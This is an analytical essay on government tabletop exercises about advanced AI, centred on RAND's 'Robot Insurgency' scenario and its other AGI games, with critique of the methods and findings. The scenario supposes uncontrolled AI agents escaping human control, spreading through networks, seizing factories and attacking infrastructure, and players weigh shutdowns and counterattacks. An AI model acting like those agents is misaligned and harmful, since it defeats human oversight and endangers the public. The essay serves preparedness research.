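# Tabletop exercises on rapid AI progress with government officials

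## What a tabletop exercise is and why governments use them for AI

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants take roles and say how they would respond to an invented crisis, without carrying out those responses. The players hear bad news, argue about what to do, and then hear how the situation has developed. The US Federal Highway Administration and the federal cybersecurity agency publish materials for running these exercises. Since about 2020, and mostly since 2025, current and former officials have used them to play through crises that fast gains in artificial intelligence might cause.

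A few terms recur in those invented crises. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A company that keeps its frontier model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so its maker cannot withdraw it. Loss of control means an AI system is acting outside human direction and nobody can readily stop it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

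People disagree about how to define AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, notes that some definitions require human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others stress how rapidly such a system could become superhuman. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* defines it as human-level or superhuman cognition "across a wide variety of tasks", without specifying how wide. The dispute matters less in a tabletop exercise, because whoever writes the scenario can state what the system is able to do. It may matter less for policy too. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together experts and policymakers, including the members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The participants broadly agreed that the dangers grow as systems become more capable and autonomous, whether or not anyone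 declares that AGI has arrived.

### How a session runs

HAIWIRE, a free tabletop exercise about AI accidents, is a very small example of how these exercises work. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses it as a test case. The players draw a card describing an incident and say what they would do. In one game, they manage a technology company whose chess-playing robot has just fractured the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at a tournament. They then draw an "inject", a plot development written beforehand. In this game, the company's employees are furious because most of them learned of the accident online or from outsiders. The players respond again, and the cycle repeats. A small group can finish in about twenty minutes.

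Exercises for officials follow this same basic format with more people. The designers write the scenario and assign roles, such as Secretary of Defense. RAND asks its players for light role-play, speaking for the interests and responsibilities of the post without imitating anyone who has held it. Play proceeds in turns, each covering a set period in the story. A turn opens with a briefing, and an expert may be on hand to answer questions about it. The facilitator, often in character as the National Security Advisor, leads the discussion and prompts the group to respond. Notetakers record what people say.

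Afterwards the organisers turn the notes into an after-action report, which describes what the players did and draws conclusions from it. Outsiders usually see only this report, so they learn only about the parts of the discussion that the organisers chose to include.

Many games also need adjudication, which means deciding what effect the players' actions have. The organisers can use rules, dice or their own judgement. HAIWIRE has no adjudication, because the next card is the same whatever the players decide.

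### Crisis meetings, free play and full-scale wargames

People often call all of these exercises wargames. Hogan and Brennen deliberately use the word for everything from a small seminar to a multi-day contest between many teams, and point out that a wargame need not be about war. In the stricter sense, a wargame is a game of conflict or competition in which the players' decisions change what happens next, and many AI exercises don't fit that definition.

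In a crisis-meeting exercise, all the players sit as one government body and advise on a scripted crisis. RAND's AGI exercises take this form, with ten to sixteen players meeting for two hours without preparation. The players may recommend anything, but their advice does not change the second half of the story, which is written in advance. Such a session can show what officials ask about first, what information they lack and which powers they want to use, but not how a rival would respond to their decisions, because nobody plays the rival. The advantage is that the format is easy to repeat, so organisers can run it with many different groups and look for points that come up each time.

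In a free-play game, rival teams choose their own actions, and those choices shape the story. The best-known AI example is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play states and AI companies. These games can last a day, and the hard part is adjudication, which means deciding what the teams' actions lead to. Hogan and Brennen illustrate it with two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that want the same province. Each leader states a plan without knowing the other's, and the moderator then has to decide what the two plans would produce together, including events that no leader ordered, such as riots or defections. Free play can therefore reveal races, misread signals and bargains, none of which can occur in a scripted meeting. But each run unfolds differently, which makes runs harder to compare, and the outcome depends partly on what the moderator finds plausible.

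The armed forces run most full-scale wargames. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes games with tens to hundreds of participants, spread over several commands, that test a military operation from logistics and diplomacy through combat to the aftermath. Players act freely within the limits of their forces, and the organisers learn whether the parts of a plan work together. A game of that size is hard to repeat, so military planners take one part of the resulting plan and replay it several times at the points where a human decision matters most. The AI exercises with officials are all much smaller, and the main thing they lose is operational detail.

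### Four purposes

A game's length and its players' freedom of action are poor guides to its purpose. In a 2020 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Elizabeth Bartels distinguished four purposes a policy game can serve. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) summarises them. The AI examples here are illustrative.

- Exploring a system: drawing out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. Officials from energy, finance and intelligence might trace what would follow if an AI agent got loose in the power grid.
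- Comparing conditions: changing a circumstance and seeing whether decisions change with it. Two groups might face the same AI-designed virus, with only one of them told that the model behind it is open-weight.
- Finding new options: looking for responses that break with the status quo. Diplomats might have to invent a way for two rival states to check that both have paused the training of a new model.
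- Evaluating players: judging what people do against a standard. An agency might time how long its duty officers take to alert the right people after a company reports that someone has stolen a frontier model.

Hogan and Brennen explain that the scheme sorts research by whether it aims to understand a problem or address it, and by whether it is at an early or mature stage. Exploration is early research aimed at understanding a problem, and evaluation is mature research aimed at addressing one.

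Comparing conditions in a game takes many runs, as Hogan and Brennen's own experiment indicates. They had language models play the leaders of Azuristan and Crimsonia and ran the crisis twenty times for each pairing of temperaments. War broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when a dove faced a hawk, and fourteen times when both were hawks. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much faith in the raw frequencies, but the pattern is clear enough. Cabinet officials don't have time to play the sixty runs this comparison required.

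RAND's AGI exercises are among the more exploratory ones. Smith and colleagues justify them by arguing that games help when nobody yet knows which factors in a problem matter or how they are related. This exploratory approach limits what the exercises can produce. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, written for officials who commission games, says that broad questions tend to produce areas for later analysis, while focused questions more often produce specific hypotheses. Girven, describing 52 runs of RAND's AGI scenarios, explicitly says that the goal is preparedness rather than prediction, so the results should not be read as forecasts.

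### From nuclear weapons to information warfare

RAND has worked on exercises like these since the 1950s, when two of its divisions built competing versions of a "Cold War Game". Hogan and Brennen treat the two versions as the classic example of a split between rigid and open-ended games that persists in the field. In a rigid game, players choose from a fixed list of moves and the rules determine the consequences. In an open-ended game, players describe what they would do, anything possible in real life is allowed, and a moderator judges the result where the story depends on it. RAND's social scientists built the open-ended version, and most tabletop exercises are also open-ended.

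The current AGI exercises descend directly from nuclear exercises run after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) examined how the United States should respond as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Working for the US Air Force, the researchers ran four series of exercises with more than 200 people from executive agencies, Congress, the military, the press and policy research. One series began with the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal. The others involved a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on a US ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. Each time, the teams drew up issues and options for a hypothetical president.

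The players reluctantly leaned towards staying out of the Soviet and South Asian crises. In the Middle East and Korea, where they saw American interests at stake, most favoured military engagement and strongly preferred conventional weapons. Millot and colleagues called the project "fundamentally exploratory". The project recorded what the Washington policy community thought when asked to consider the aftermath of a nuclear attack, but it could not test whether that thinking was correct.

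Two years later, RAND applied the method to a subject much more like AI. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, describe a field that was evolving fast, had no agreed definition and was technically difficult for the people who would have to make policy on it. They ran a "Day After" exercise six times between January and June 1995 with senior security officials and representatives of the telecommunications and computer industries. The scenario was a conflict with Iran around 2000 in which attacks on information systems reached the United States.

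Much of what the players concluded is still familiar thirty years later. They warned that the government might not know that an attack was under way or who was behind it. They widely agreed that somebody in the Executive Office of the President had to be in charge, but split over whether domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence should work more closely together. They liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure" that would keep the country functioning through an attack, but were unsure how to build it.

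Participants reached no consensus on how grave the threat was. Molander and colleagues noticed that opinions nearly always shifted during an exercise, and compare this with their own experience of seeing more hard problems the longer they worked on the subject. The shift may reflect learning, or it may be the effect of spending an afternoon inside a disaster story. Six runs of a scenario that the designers kept revising are not enough to tell which. The exercises were more useful for identifying questions, such as who is in charge and who can tell an attack from an accident, than for measuring danger.

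### The case for gaming AGI

The main argument for doing the same with AGI comes from *Riding the Coming Wave*, a 2025 working paper by Joel Predd, a RAND researcher and co-author of *Infinite Potential*. Smith and colleagues restate it briefly. Predd argues that AGI's effects may be very large while nobody can say what form they will take. If so, a government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policy made in advance. Its policy will more probably grow out of crises and incidents that force a response. But the government will respond better to a crisis if it has already written contingency plans and built the capabilities they call for. It can use games to find out what those plans would need to contain.

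The case for these exercises depends mostly on the claim that crises will drive policy. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, support this claim with recent examples. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab uprisings pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. They argue that in each case leaders could see many of the underlying forces but had not planned for the hardest version of events.

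These are good examples of surprise, but they were chosen because they surprised governments. The list leaves out dangers that governments headed off with early policy, since those never became crises. I think Predd can concede some of this, because the argument requires only the weaker claim that some serious AI crisis will arrive before the policy for it does, which is much easier to accept.

If nobody can foresee AGI's effects well enough to legislate for them, governments may not be able to foresee them well enough to plan for them either, and a plan for the wrong crisis may be of little use. The best response is to look for steps that would help in many different crises. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a particular risk materialises. Backup communications are a plausible candidate, since they help against a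 hostile state, a criminal gang or a runaway AI system.

Governments also seem to improvise badly. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that crises seldom create new governance mechanisms and more often put existing ones to work through rapid policy change. It recommends preparing draft agreements, expert networks and diplomatic back-channels beforehand. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* makes a similar point about legislatures, arguing that the chance to pass something is brief and unpredictable, and that the organisations that shape the response tend to be those that arrive with finished proposals.

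Planning for crises could displace efforts to prevent them. Officials have limited time, and a government that has rehearsed its response may feel safer than it is. This concern is most serious for loss of control, where there may be no good response to rehearse. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, whose author spent five years in emergency humanitarian work, replies that preparedness and prevention complement each other. Some incidents will get past any prevention, and rules on how companies train their models do not settle who will then decide whether an incident is an international emergency, how to inform a public that is receiving many false messages, or how to keep governments in contact with each other.

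The reply shows that a government needs both, but not that it will fund both. But the two are less distinct than the objection implies. When RAND's players faced AI agents that had already spread through the world's networks, many doubted that any response would work. They asked instead for things a government would have to build before the crisis, such as infrastructure that could survive the attack.

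## Inside one exercise: RAND's simulated attack by uncontrolled AI agents

Those players were taking part in Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND ran four times, each with a different group, over two months from spring 2025. Smith and colleagues published the results that October. By then, according to Girven, RAND had accumulated nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, of which the four Robot Insurgency runs account for roughly 100. The exercise is still worth examining closely because the organisers published an outline of the script, the make-up of each group and, for most of their findings, the number of groups that raised them.

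The scenario combines a massive cyberattack that uses AI, perhaps on a government's orders, with loss of control over AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Smith and colleagues combined them because a rogue agent would have to act through computer networks, at least at first, so a government might need many of the same tools against both. They admit that nobody knows how a loss of control would unfold, but emphasised it because the harm could be so large. RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts. Some of the donors, such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

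### The two hours

The players act as the Principals Committee, the meeting of US cabinet-level national security officials. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players receive courses of action drawn up by their imaginary staffs, discuss them, and recommend to the President what to do. The team scheduled a session only when it was confident that at least ten people would attend.

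RAND usually sets its stories 12 to 18 months ahead, because AI is improving fast and the team wants to know what a crisis might look like soon. The attack in Robot Insurgency is set even sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the first runs. RAND tells players to assume that politics, foreign relations and the weak points in computer systems are much as they are today, unless the script specifies otherwise. This keeps them from inventing a better-prepared government than the one they know, but it also creates a mismatch, because the AI can seize factories while everyone else is still defending with the tools of 2025.

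In turn 1, the committee meets after a cyberattack on cyber-physical systems (equipment that runs on software), including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and parts of the water and power supply. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country. An invented intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to discuss who might be, how to respond, and how to prevent another attack. Their options include military action against states that might be involved, and shutting down digital systems in case AI agents are spreading through them.

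Turn 2 is set a week later. The committee now has confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act for themselves, for example by taking over factories. They are damaging economies and armed forces, nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate. The players reconsider what to recommend. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their earlier advice with hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the disaster to steps that might have prevented or softened it.

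### The players

The four groups were very different from one another.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
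| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places. They filled all 11 places in run 4 but only six of the 39 in the other three runs, which were mainly exercises with analysts. In run 3, one current or former staff member sat with eleven analysts, nine of them junior. An analyst who plays the Treasury Secretary may argue well but is less likely than an official to know what the Treasury can do in a week.

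The officials who attended were experienced. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from several administrations, as well as civil servants who had worked on high-level national security and technology decisions. They generally had five or more years in senior roles. Most of the current officials were civil servants, and several were from the military. Three groups included principals. Smith and colleagues report that two of these had principals playing posts they knew first-hand, so in at least one run a principal seems to have played an unfamiliar post.

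The team first looked for people whose current or most recent office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added people from agencies with national security responsibilities that AGI might affect, people whom other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Smith and colleagues name the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce, and the intelligence community. They do not mention the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, which have much of the responsibility for protecting infrastructure and the power grid. They also list no category for people from AI companies or utilities, although the players repeatedly wanted such companies to help. People who were not in the room may therefore have known some of what the players did not.

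### From notes to findings

After each session, RAND analysts who watched it sort the notes under three headings. A "key issue" is a judgement that the players' decisions depended on, often visible because the players disagreed about it. A "capability" is something the players wished the government had, and a "playbook" is a plan they wished somebody had already written.

For example, the players wanted to shut down the dangerous machines but did not know which ones they could stop individually, and the analysts listed that uncertainty as a key issue. They listed the ability to carry out a targeted shutdown with the companies that make and run the machines as a capability, and a plan for doing so without catastrophic effects on the population as a playbook. Key issues require analysis or intelligence, capabilities require investment, and playbooks require planning.

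The result is a list of seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. These nineteen entries overlap, and four of them are about shutting things down. The notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so some entries reflect the analysts' interpretation rather than participants' requests.

Smith and colleagues trace nine of the nineteen items to all four runs, two to two runs, and one to a single run. They attribute the other seven only to "participants". Everyone in run 4 was a current or former official, so the items that came up in all four runs are the safest to treat as the views of officials. Smith and colleagues do not identify the runs behind the items that came up in only one or two, and those items may have come entirely from analysts. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as it went along, so the groups did not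 face exactly the same problem.

### Who did it?

All four groups discussed who had launched the attack, as the exercise invited them to. Their preferred responses to each suspect are more informative.

If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, the government would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

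The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government would struggle to rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to cooperate closely on network security. The script makes the dilemma harder, because a committee that prepared to confront China in turn 1 would learn a week later that it needed China's help. Smith and colleagues describe the options that players weighed but not the advice each group settled on, so it is unclear whether any group made that mistake.

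The largest decisions thus had to wait for attribution, which means establishing who or what caused the attack. In all four runs, several players suggested that the government invest in analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks more quickly.

However, players in every run also worried that more attacks were coming. They said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. Fear of another attack therefore gives the committee a strong reason to act before it knows who the attacker is, which is what it most needs to know before acting.

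Attribution is also harder when the attacker is software that can act by itself. Players wanted to be able to find out where an agent came from or who owned it, and whether an attack was intentional or an accident. Smith and colleagues do not report how many runs included either request. Suppose investigators discover that the agent attacking a water system runs on a Chinese company's model. The Chinese government may have ordered the attack, the agent may have escaped from the company that built it, or, if the model is open-weight, a criminal in Ohio may have downloaded it. Identifying the model would not show which of these had happened, and each calls for a different response. The players avoided most of this difficulty because turn 2 began by confirming that the agents were uncontrolled, but a real committee might have to choose a response without that confirmation.

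To answer such questions, the players wanted the government to be able to capture copies of an AI model and study them quickly, but they were unsure how to arrange this. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, so the government might need a standing partnership with those companies instead of its own team. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing. Smith and colleagues feature this analysis capability prominently among their main conclusions, but again do not say how many groups asked for it.

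### What to do before anyone knows

Players also looked for responses that did not depend on the answer, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret options. They suggested strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. The account does not give the number of groups that suggested each one.

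No-regret actions are one of the more useful ideas to come out of the exercise, because a committee can take them while the investigation continues. But a government could still regret some of them. A step can make sense against China, terrorists and a rogue AI alike and still do serious harm. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital or a bank that depends on it, and the government would certainly regret that if the data centre turned out to be clean. Strengthening defences takes much longer than a week, so it is a no-regret action mainly for a government that starts before the attack.

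The players expected their emergency measures to significantly affect the economy and society, but they did not know by how much and asked for estimates. Smith and colleagues list this as a key issue but do not say in how many runs it came up. A government could now commission an estimate of what it would cost to isolate a large data centre for three days, and a no-regret option would be much easier to recommend with that figure.

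### Switching things off

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the affected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but also questioned whether the United States could carry out a shutdown on that scale.

In the 1995 exercise on information warfare, Molander and colleagues found broad agreement that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some players doubted it would even be possible in a crisis. Thirty years later, doubts about feasibility remained, but the players wanted to do it anyway. The scenario may partly explain the difference. A hijacked car can kill people for as long as it is running, so there is an obvious case for stopping it. The script also included shutting down digital systems among the measures for the committee to consider.

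Because switching off everything looked impossible and very harmful, the players asked about switching off only the riskiest systems. According to Smith and colleagues, the government would then have to know which cyber-physical systems are in use in the country. It would also need a way to quickly contact the companies that own and run them, including foreign companies, since many robots are imported. The machines might need shutdown switches and manual backups.

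Some players wanted physical off switches built into robots, because a command sent over the network may not stop a robot that an attacker already controls. In the two runs where players worked backwards to what the government could have done earlier, they discussed the risks to security and civil rights of putting such switches into a great many connected products. A switch that lets the government turn off every delivery robot in a city would be an attractive target for attackers. Players also questioned whether working with so many manufacturers was feasible.

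The players had a similar difficulty with infrastructure. They wanted to take the most vulnerable parts offline before the attacker reached them, but did not know which parts those were, so they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list consists of broad categories, such as energy and health care, that cover much of what a modern country needs to function. It does not identify which specific facilities to disconnect first. Smith and colleagues do not say how many groups had this problem. The absence of Homeland Security from the departments they name matters most here, because an official from that department might have had a more detailed answer or might have confirmed that there isn't one.

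### An opponent with no known aims

Once the players learned in turn 2 that they were facing uncontrolled AI agents, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by one of the exercise's designers, examines the feasibility and risks of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the use of specialised AI tools.

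In all four runs, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. They wanted a plan for continuing to develop and deploy defensive AI during a cyberattack. This is hard to reconcile with the wish to isolate data centres, because defensive AI would have to run in data centres too. A useful playbook would have to specify in advance which data centres the government most needs to keep running.

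The groups also agreed that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They thought it would help to set up a back channel to Beijing on this particular danger in advance, so that both sides would already be familiar with the problem. More generally, players in every run wanted plans for organising international cooperation quickly, since a week is little time to build a coalition.

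Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos, though Smith and colleagues do not give a count. Rivals can talk to each other while remaining on guard, but doing both would be difficult in the middle of a crisis. If American forces go on alert to discourage opportunism, Chinese officials may reasonably ask whether the story about a rogue AI is a cover for something else. A channel set up before the crisis would be valuable because the American side could use it to explain the alert.

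In the script, the agents had no known motives and never replied to anyone, so players were left guessing at what they were dealing with. They wanted to better understand what might motivate a rogue AI, partly so that they could try to communicate with it. They also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that is neither a state nor a person and exists mostly in computer networks. Smith and colleagues do not say in how many runs players raised either point.

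All four groups expected much of the country's critical infrastructure to be compromised, possibly beyond easy recovery. They therefore wanted backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care. Every group also recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society.

Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks on which such coordination depends, and that the government would need another secure means of communication. The other groups recommended the same kind of coordination, apparently without considering whether those networks would work. Smith and colleagues' summary attributes the need for secure communications to "many participants", although the point probably came from one group. The number of runs in which a point arose reflects how readily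 people think of it, and is a poor measure of its importance. This point may be among the most important in the exercise, because a back channel to Beijing or a deal with robot manufacturers is of little use to a government that cannot get a message through.

### What to ask of the public

Players discussed the public's reaction in two of the four runs. In turn 1, they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. In turn 2, they also worried about what people might do to protect themselves.

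Neither group reached a consensus on what the government should ask civilians to do. Some participants argued that the danger justified something like civil defence, in which ordinary people might even destroy machines that could be turned against them. Others replied that such vigilantism would wreck equipment the country needed to get through the crisis and could make the damage worse. Both groups agreed that the government would need to communicate effectively whatever it decided.

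The disagreement depends partly on which machines are dangerous, a question the players had already failed to answer. If the government can identify one model of delivery robot as compromised, it can ask people to remove the batteries from that model and leave everything else alone. Otherwise, it has to choose between telling people to do nothing and telling them to be afraid of every machine they own. A plan for public messages would therefore have a large gap without a plan for targeted shutdowns.

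Surprisingly, the subject came up in only two runs. The scenario begins with 26 deaths in a major city, and any real government would have to address the public within hours. Perhaps the players, acting as national security officials, assumed that someone else would handle this.

### Giving players what they asked for

Participants made these lists after two hours with an unfamiliar problem, and they could be wrong about what they would need. Faster attribution might let a committee agree at once, or it might only reveal that the members also disagree about how far to trust China.

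Smith and colleagues plan to find out by running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities. In one version, the committee would be able to analyse and attribute the cyberattack quickly. In another, the scenario would include earlier investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The team would observe whether these advantages helped and use the results to decide which capabilities are most worth developing. Future groups might also critique finished playbooks, which should be easier than writing plans from scratch during an emergency.

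These reruns would be clearly better than asking people what they want. They would be most informative if the new tools were imperfect, as real ones are. A committee told for certain that a rogue AI is the culprit has a much easier job than one given a 70 per cent probability, with the intelligence agencies split over the rest. The groups would also have to be similar. If officials with an attribution tool do better than junior analysts without one, the tool may not be the reason.

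RAND does not appear to have published results from such a rerun, though its programme has kept growing. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a short description of the programme, puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations. In November 2026, Smith and colleagues, by then a partly different team, reported on 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. They again set out the issues, capabilities and playbooks players believed they would need.

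## RAND's other scenarios: an AGI race, a cyber surprise and an engineered virus

The economic games are part of a programme that was already large a year earlier. In October 2025 Girven counted 52 runs, an average of about six per scenario, with 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's later figure of "hundreds" of simulations covers industry leaders, academics and international partners as well as policymakers, so it is a poor guide to how many more officials have played.

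In February 2025, Mitre and Predd listed five problems that AGI could create for national security: a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in the balance of power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act as agents in their own right, and instability as states compete. The scenarios fit this list closely. Robot Insurgency is about AI agents, Cyber Surprise about a new weapon, Viral Uplift about who can make a biological weapon, and Two Moonshots about competition between states.

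| Scenario | Runs | What goes wrong | Whom the players face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, then a US company says it has AGI already | China |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China suddenly pulls ahead in AI-enabled cyber operations | China |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Unknown at first, then the agents |
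| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while others race to get similar weapons | Several states and non-state groups |

### Two Moonshots: who reaches AGI first

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a technology race. In turn 1, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. The Apollo programme, the original moonshot, cost more than that in today's money but took over a decade. In turn 2, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

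In Girven's shorter account of the scenario, China announces the programme itself. A player might reasonably treat the two versions differently, because a government that announces a target may be bluffing or trying to rally its own industry, while a decision that spies uncover is more likely to be sincere if their intelligence is correct.

In each turn, the players had to judge a technical claim that they could not check from the meeting room: first whether China could plausibly build AGI in a year, and then whether the American company had really built it. To assess the Chinese timetable, a government would want to know about the programme's chips, electricity and researchers. To assess the company's claim, it would want to test the system, ideally on problems that the company had never seen. It would also have to remember that the company was using this claim to ask for help.

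#### How a definition becomes a policy

The Two Moonshots script leaves the meaning of AGI open, because the company only asserts that its threshold counts as AGI. Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

Two officials can agree on every fact in a briefing and still disagree about whether there is an emergency, because they mean different things by AGI. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce takes it to mean software that can do most office work as well as a person. That would be enormously valuable, but companies and armed forces would need years to reorganise around it, so a country that got there six months late might lose little. The Secretary of War takes AGI to mean a system that can improve itself until it outperforms every human researcher. Six months could then be decisive,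 because the first system would already be designing its successor while the rival's engineers were catching up.

Players disagreed about whether AGI brings a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting benefit from reaching it first. They debated how the United States would be at risk if China reached AGI before an American company did. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether an early lead would last and what it would be useful for. The more a player believed in a lasting lead, the more seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make relations with China more dangerous.

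Both secretaries could draw on the history of nuclear weapons to support their case. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But an atomic bomb cannot help to design a better bomb, and the case for a lasting AGI advantage rests mostly on the idea that AGI could speed up AI research. If so, intelligence analysts would need to know how much the leading system speeds up its owner's research, and how easily a rival could copy or steal the results.

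Advice also depended on which danger players feared more. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China that would protect people in both countries over the longer term.

A self-improving system is the kind of AGI that would make a first-mover advantage most plausible, but also the kind its owner would find hardest to control. A player who accepts the Secretary of War's definition therefore has strong reasons both to hurry and to stop, while one who thinks of AGI as very good office software has less reason to do either.

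#### Skipping the normal process

Players who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, and Predd and colleagues note that carrying it out would mean bypassing the government's traditional processes. Normally, staff from several departments work through a proposal, lawyers review it, and deputies argue over it before it reaches the cabinet, and Congress has to approve new spending. This can easily take longer than the 12 months the scenario allows.

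The argument for skipping steps is that if whoever builds AGI first keeps the advantage permanently, and the race will be over within a year, a government that follows its usual timetable will lose. The argument is valid, but it depends on its premises, which the usual process would check. A committee that bypasses review because a company says it has AGI gives up its best chance of finding out if the company is mistaken.

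A government could avoid much of this problem by checking earlier. If its own experts had been testing the company's systems for a year, they might be able to assess the new claim in days. This is the best reason for the players' interest in a standing capability to understand frontier AI, both in the United States and abroad. A short emergency procedure that still includes a technical review would also help, because officials would not have to choose between the full process and none.

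#### What the companies would get

Players also debated what was holding the AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

These measures work on very different timescales. A large power station usually takes more than a year to build, so relaxing the rules for building one would do little in a 12-month race, though it might matter a great deal in a longer one. The government could hand over data within weeks, but data is much harder to take back than money. Once a company has trained a model on classified material, deleting the files does not remove what the model has learned, and anybody who steals the model may get some of it too. Sharing data is therefore the quickest form of help but also one of the riskiest, and it would tempt the players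 who thought there was no time for review.

Players stressed that the government needed a framework for dealing with the companies that build advanced AI. In the scenario, an American company makes a request and the committee has to respond. Without terms agreed in advance, officials would be negotiating security requirements, access to the model and any public stake in it when the company's bargaining position was strongest. They would have a stronger position if they settled these terms while AGI was still hypothetical and several companies wanted the government's business.

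### Cyber Surprise: a rival that is already ahead

In Cyber Surprise, the other scenario that RAND ran six times, China has already moved ahead, suddenly, in cyber operations that use AI. The Secretary of Commerce and the Secretary of War could hold the same views about AGI as before, but those views would hardly matter, because the danger comes from a particular ability, whatever the system behind it is called.

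The designers also name the rival at the outset, unlike in Robot Insurgency, where the committee spent the first turn guessing who the attacker was. The size of the lead is still hard to judge. A government can count an opponent's ships, but it learns about an opponent's cyber tools mostly by catching them in use, and it does not catch the best ones. An estimate based on known intrusions could be much too low. After a shock, it could also be too high if officials blame China for every network failure.

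Retaliation is less attractive for a government that is behind. China might answer a cyberattack with its better tools, and economic or military pressure would widen the dispute. Improving defences is safer but slow, because thousands of companies and public bodies run the networks that need fixing. A sudden lead is dangerous mainly because the attacker can use its new tools before defences improve.

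*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a separate RAND study, covers similar ground from the perspective of government decision-making. It recommends that the US government expand its pool of AI expertise and access, make critical infrastructure more resilient, build AI responsibly into its cyber defences and keep running wargames. The first three closely resemble what players asked for in Robot Insurgency, which makes them good candidates for no-regret actions.

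### Viral Uplift: an accident and an arms race

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. "Uplift" means the extra ability that AI gives someone who wants to do harm. The series is the largest of the four, with more than twice as many players as Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons.

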